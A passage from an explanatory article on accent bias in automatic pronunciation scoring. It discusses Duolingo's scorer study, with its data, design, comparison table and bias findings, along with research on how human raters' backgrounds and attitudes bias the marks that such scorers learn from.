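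Speech can score well against a local norm even if outsiders can't follow it. A class of Spanish speakers may understand one another's English consonants perfectly and get top marks, then find that Czech colleagues struggle to understand them. Getting used to the accent would help listeners in a long meeting, but less in a ten-second call to an emergency operator. The term "target population" is also ambiguous, because it can mean either the learners or the people they will talk to, who may be different groups. Learners who take an international test could end up talking to almost anyone, so for such a test the third target becomes much the same as the second.

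The annotators in the paper's own experiment applied a standard American norm, but the paper's advice is useful whichever target a developer prefers. Developers should state whose perception the score represents, train and test against those people's judgements where possible, and use a native norm only where the setting justifies it.

### Duolingo's scorer

Human ratings can replace native speech as the standard for any of these targets. The model learns to predict the raters' marks, so the raters and their instructions determine what counts as good pronunciation. *Developing an Automatic Pronunciation Scorer* (Cai, Naismith and colleagues, 2025, in the journal *Language Learning*) describes such a scorer for the Duolingo English Test. All six authors work for Duolingo, which sells the test.

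The dataset contained 2,624 recordings from 1,312 test takers, each about 30 seconds of a spontaneous answer. The non-native speakers had 29 L1s, and about a tenth of the recordings came from native speakers of English. Raters gave each recording one mark from 1 to 6, corresponding to A1 to C2, using the new CEFR descriptors. Two raters marked the main set of 2,312 recordings, and both marked about a fifth of them. On those, their marks had a rank correlation of 0.84 and never differed by more than two levels.

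The scorer has four steps:

1. Whisper transcribes the answer, and the program treats the transcript as the text the speaker meant to say.
2. The program divides the answer into segments, usually of 10 to 35 words, and aligns each with the recording.
3. A neural network compares each phone with a representation of the expected phone, which it learned from varied speakers.
4. The network combines the results into words and then segments, and predicts a mark. The final score is the average over the segments, weighted by their length.

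The first step can still introduce accent bias. If Whisper mishears a word, the program compares the speaker with the wrong phones.

The table compares the scorer with others on the same recordings. The first column is the rank correlation with the human marks, and the second measures agreement on the six levels, where 1 is perfect.

| | Correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Second human rater | 0.86 | 0.87 |
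| Duolingo's scorer | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Microsoft, prosody score | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Microsoft, pronunciation score | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Whisper's confidence | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Duolingo's design, trained on speechocean762 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| GOP | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The same design performed much worse when trained on speechocean762, so the training ratings matter a lot. The comparison can't show why, because speechocean762 differs in its speakers, task and marking criteria.

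Duolingo's scorer also learned from the same raters who supplied the test marks, so some of its lead over the other scorers probably comes from learning the raters' habits. Cai and colleagues say they split the recordings randomly into five parts. They trained on four and tested on the fifth, in rotation. Each person supplied two recordings, so unless the researchers kept each pair in the same part, the training data included many of the test speakers.

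Cai and colleagues then checked for bias with differential feature functioning, comparing the scores of people who had the same human mark. Men and women got nearly equal scores, but the scorer marked down speakers from two of 14 language groups. For speakers of Indo-Aryan languages, such as Hindi and Bengali, they suggest that the scorer picked up the group's lower average rating. That seems a weak explanation, because the average was only 0.14 standard deviations below everyone else's. They also mention errors by the speech recogniser or the phone model as possible causes.

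Every scorer gave Windows users lower scores than Mac users with the same human mark, and Duolingo's scorer had the largest gap. The training data are a more convincing explanation here, because Windows users' average rating was 0.48 standard deviations lower and their recordings were slightly noisier. The scorer may have learned to treat poor sound quality as poor pronunciation. Cai and colleagues use the operating system as a rough indicator of wealth, so this bias may disadvantage poorer candidates.

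The results for the other 12 language groups are only partly reassuring. Most groups had 78 to 115 speakers, giving a margin of error of roughly 0.1 standard deviations, so the test could have missed a bias of that size. On the other hand, about one of the 16 comparisons would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level.

Cai and colleagues wrote that they would have to address the scorer's limitations before using it in the live test. Duolingo has since said that it balanced the training data across devices and language backgrounds, simulated different recording conditions and added accented speech with estimated scores. An updated version now helps mark the test, but Duolingo's account includes no new bias figures.

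### Bias in the ratings

A scorer trained on human marks can copy the raters' biases. In *Raters' L2 background as a potential source of bias* (Winke, Gass and Myford, 2013), 107 raters marked 432 TOEFL answers from 72 people, 24 each with Spanish, Chinese and Korean as their L1. The study focused on raters who had learned one of these languages as an L2. Those who had learned Spanish were significantly more lenient with Spanish speakers, and those who had learned Chinese were more lenient with Chinese speakers.

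If a company hired mostly raters who had studied Spanish, its scorer would probably learn their leniency toward Spanish accents. Adding more raters of the same kind would make the marks more consistent but wouldn't remove the leniency. The usual bias check would miss it because it relies on those marks. This risk applies to Duolingo's scorer, since nearly nine in ten of its training recordings came from a set marked by two people.

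Later research suggests that accent familiarity is only part of the problem. Bogorevich (2018), in *Cognitive Processes of Native and Nonnative Teachers as Raters*, had teachers think aloud as they marked. Their scores varied with how familiar they were with the accent and with what they paid attention to while listening and deciding. *Revisiting raters' accent familiarity in speaking tests* reports an experiment with 100 experienced raters, who were either familiar or unfamiliar with Brazilian or Papua New Guinean accents. Some only heard the speakers and others also saw them. Familiarity affected comprehensibility ratings, but whether raters could see the speakers had a stronger effect. Marks from sound alone may therefore differ from those an examiner would give face to face.

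Raters' attitudes also affect their scores. In *Testing the malleability of teachers' judgments of second language speech*, researchers negatively biased teachers before they rated L2 speakers. Native-speaker teachers then gave lower marks for accent, comprehensibility and the accuracy of vowels and consonants, but not for intonation or flow. Non-native teachers gave favourable ratings on all five measures. The lowered marks include those developers would use to train a phone-level scorer.

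Lopez Saenz tried to separate raters' biases from the speech itself. Three trained phoneticians had marked errors in the English of young learners in the Netherlands. He modelled each phonetician's judgement as

judgement = A(recording) + b(recording, phonetician)

where A is a part shared by all three and b is the individual's bias. Two neural networks learn the two parts together, but only the second receives the phonetician's identity. The model could indicate which phoneticians and which phones were most prone to bias. In another experiment, models trained on different phoneticians were sensitive to different information about the speakers, such as their language background.

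The method can't find a bias that all the raters share. Suppose the three phoneticians give a vowel 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The model could set A to 0.6, with biases of −0.1, 0 and +0.1. Setting A to 0.8, with biases of −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, would fit the marks just as well, and would be correct if all three disliked the accent and a fair score was 0.8. Lopez Saenz similarly says that when test organisations train their raters to a common standard, they produce "an agreement on the bias rather than an assessment free of bias".

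A developer could check the panel's ratings by having other listeners write down what learners say, as Munro and Derwing did, and seeing whether equally intelligible speakers get different marks. Those listeners would need to come from the audience that the score is supposed to represent, because their experience with accents would affect how much they understood.
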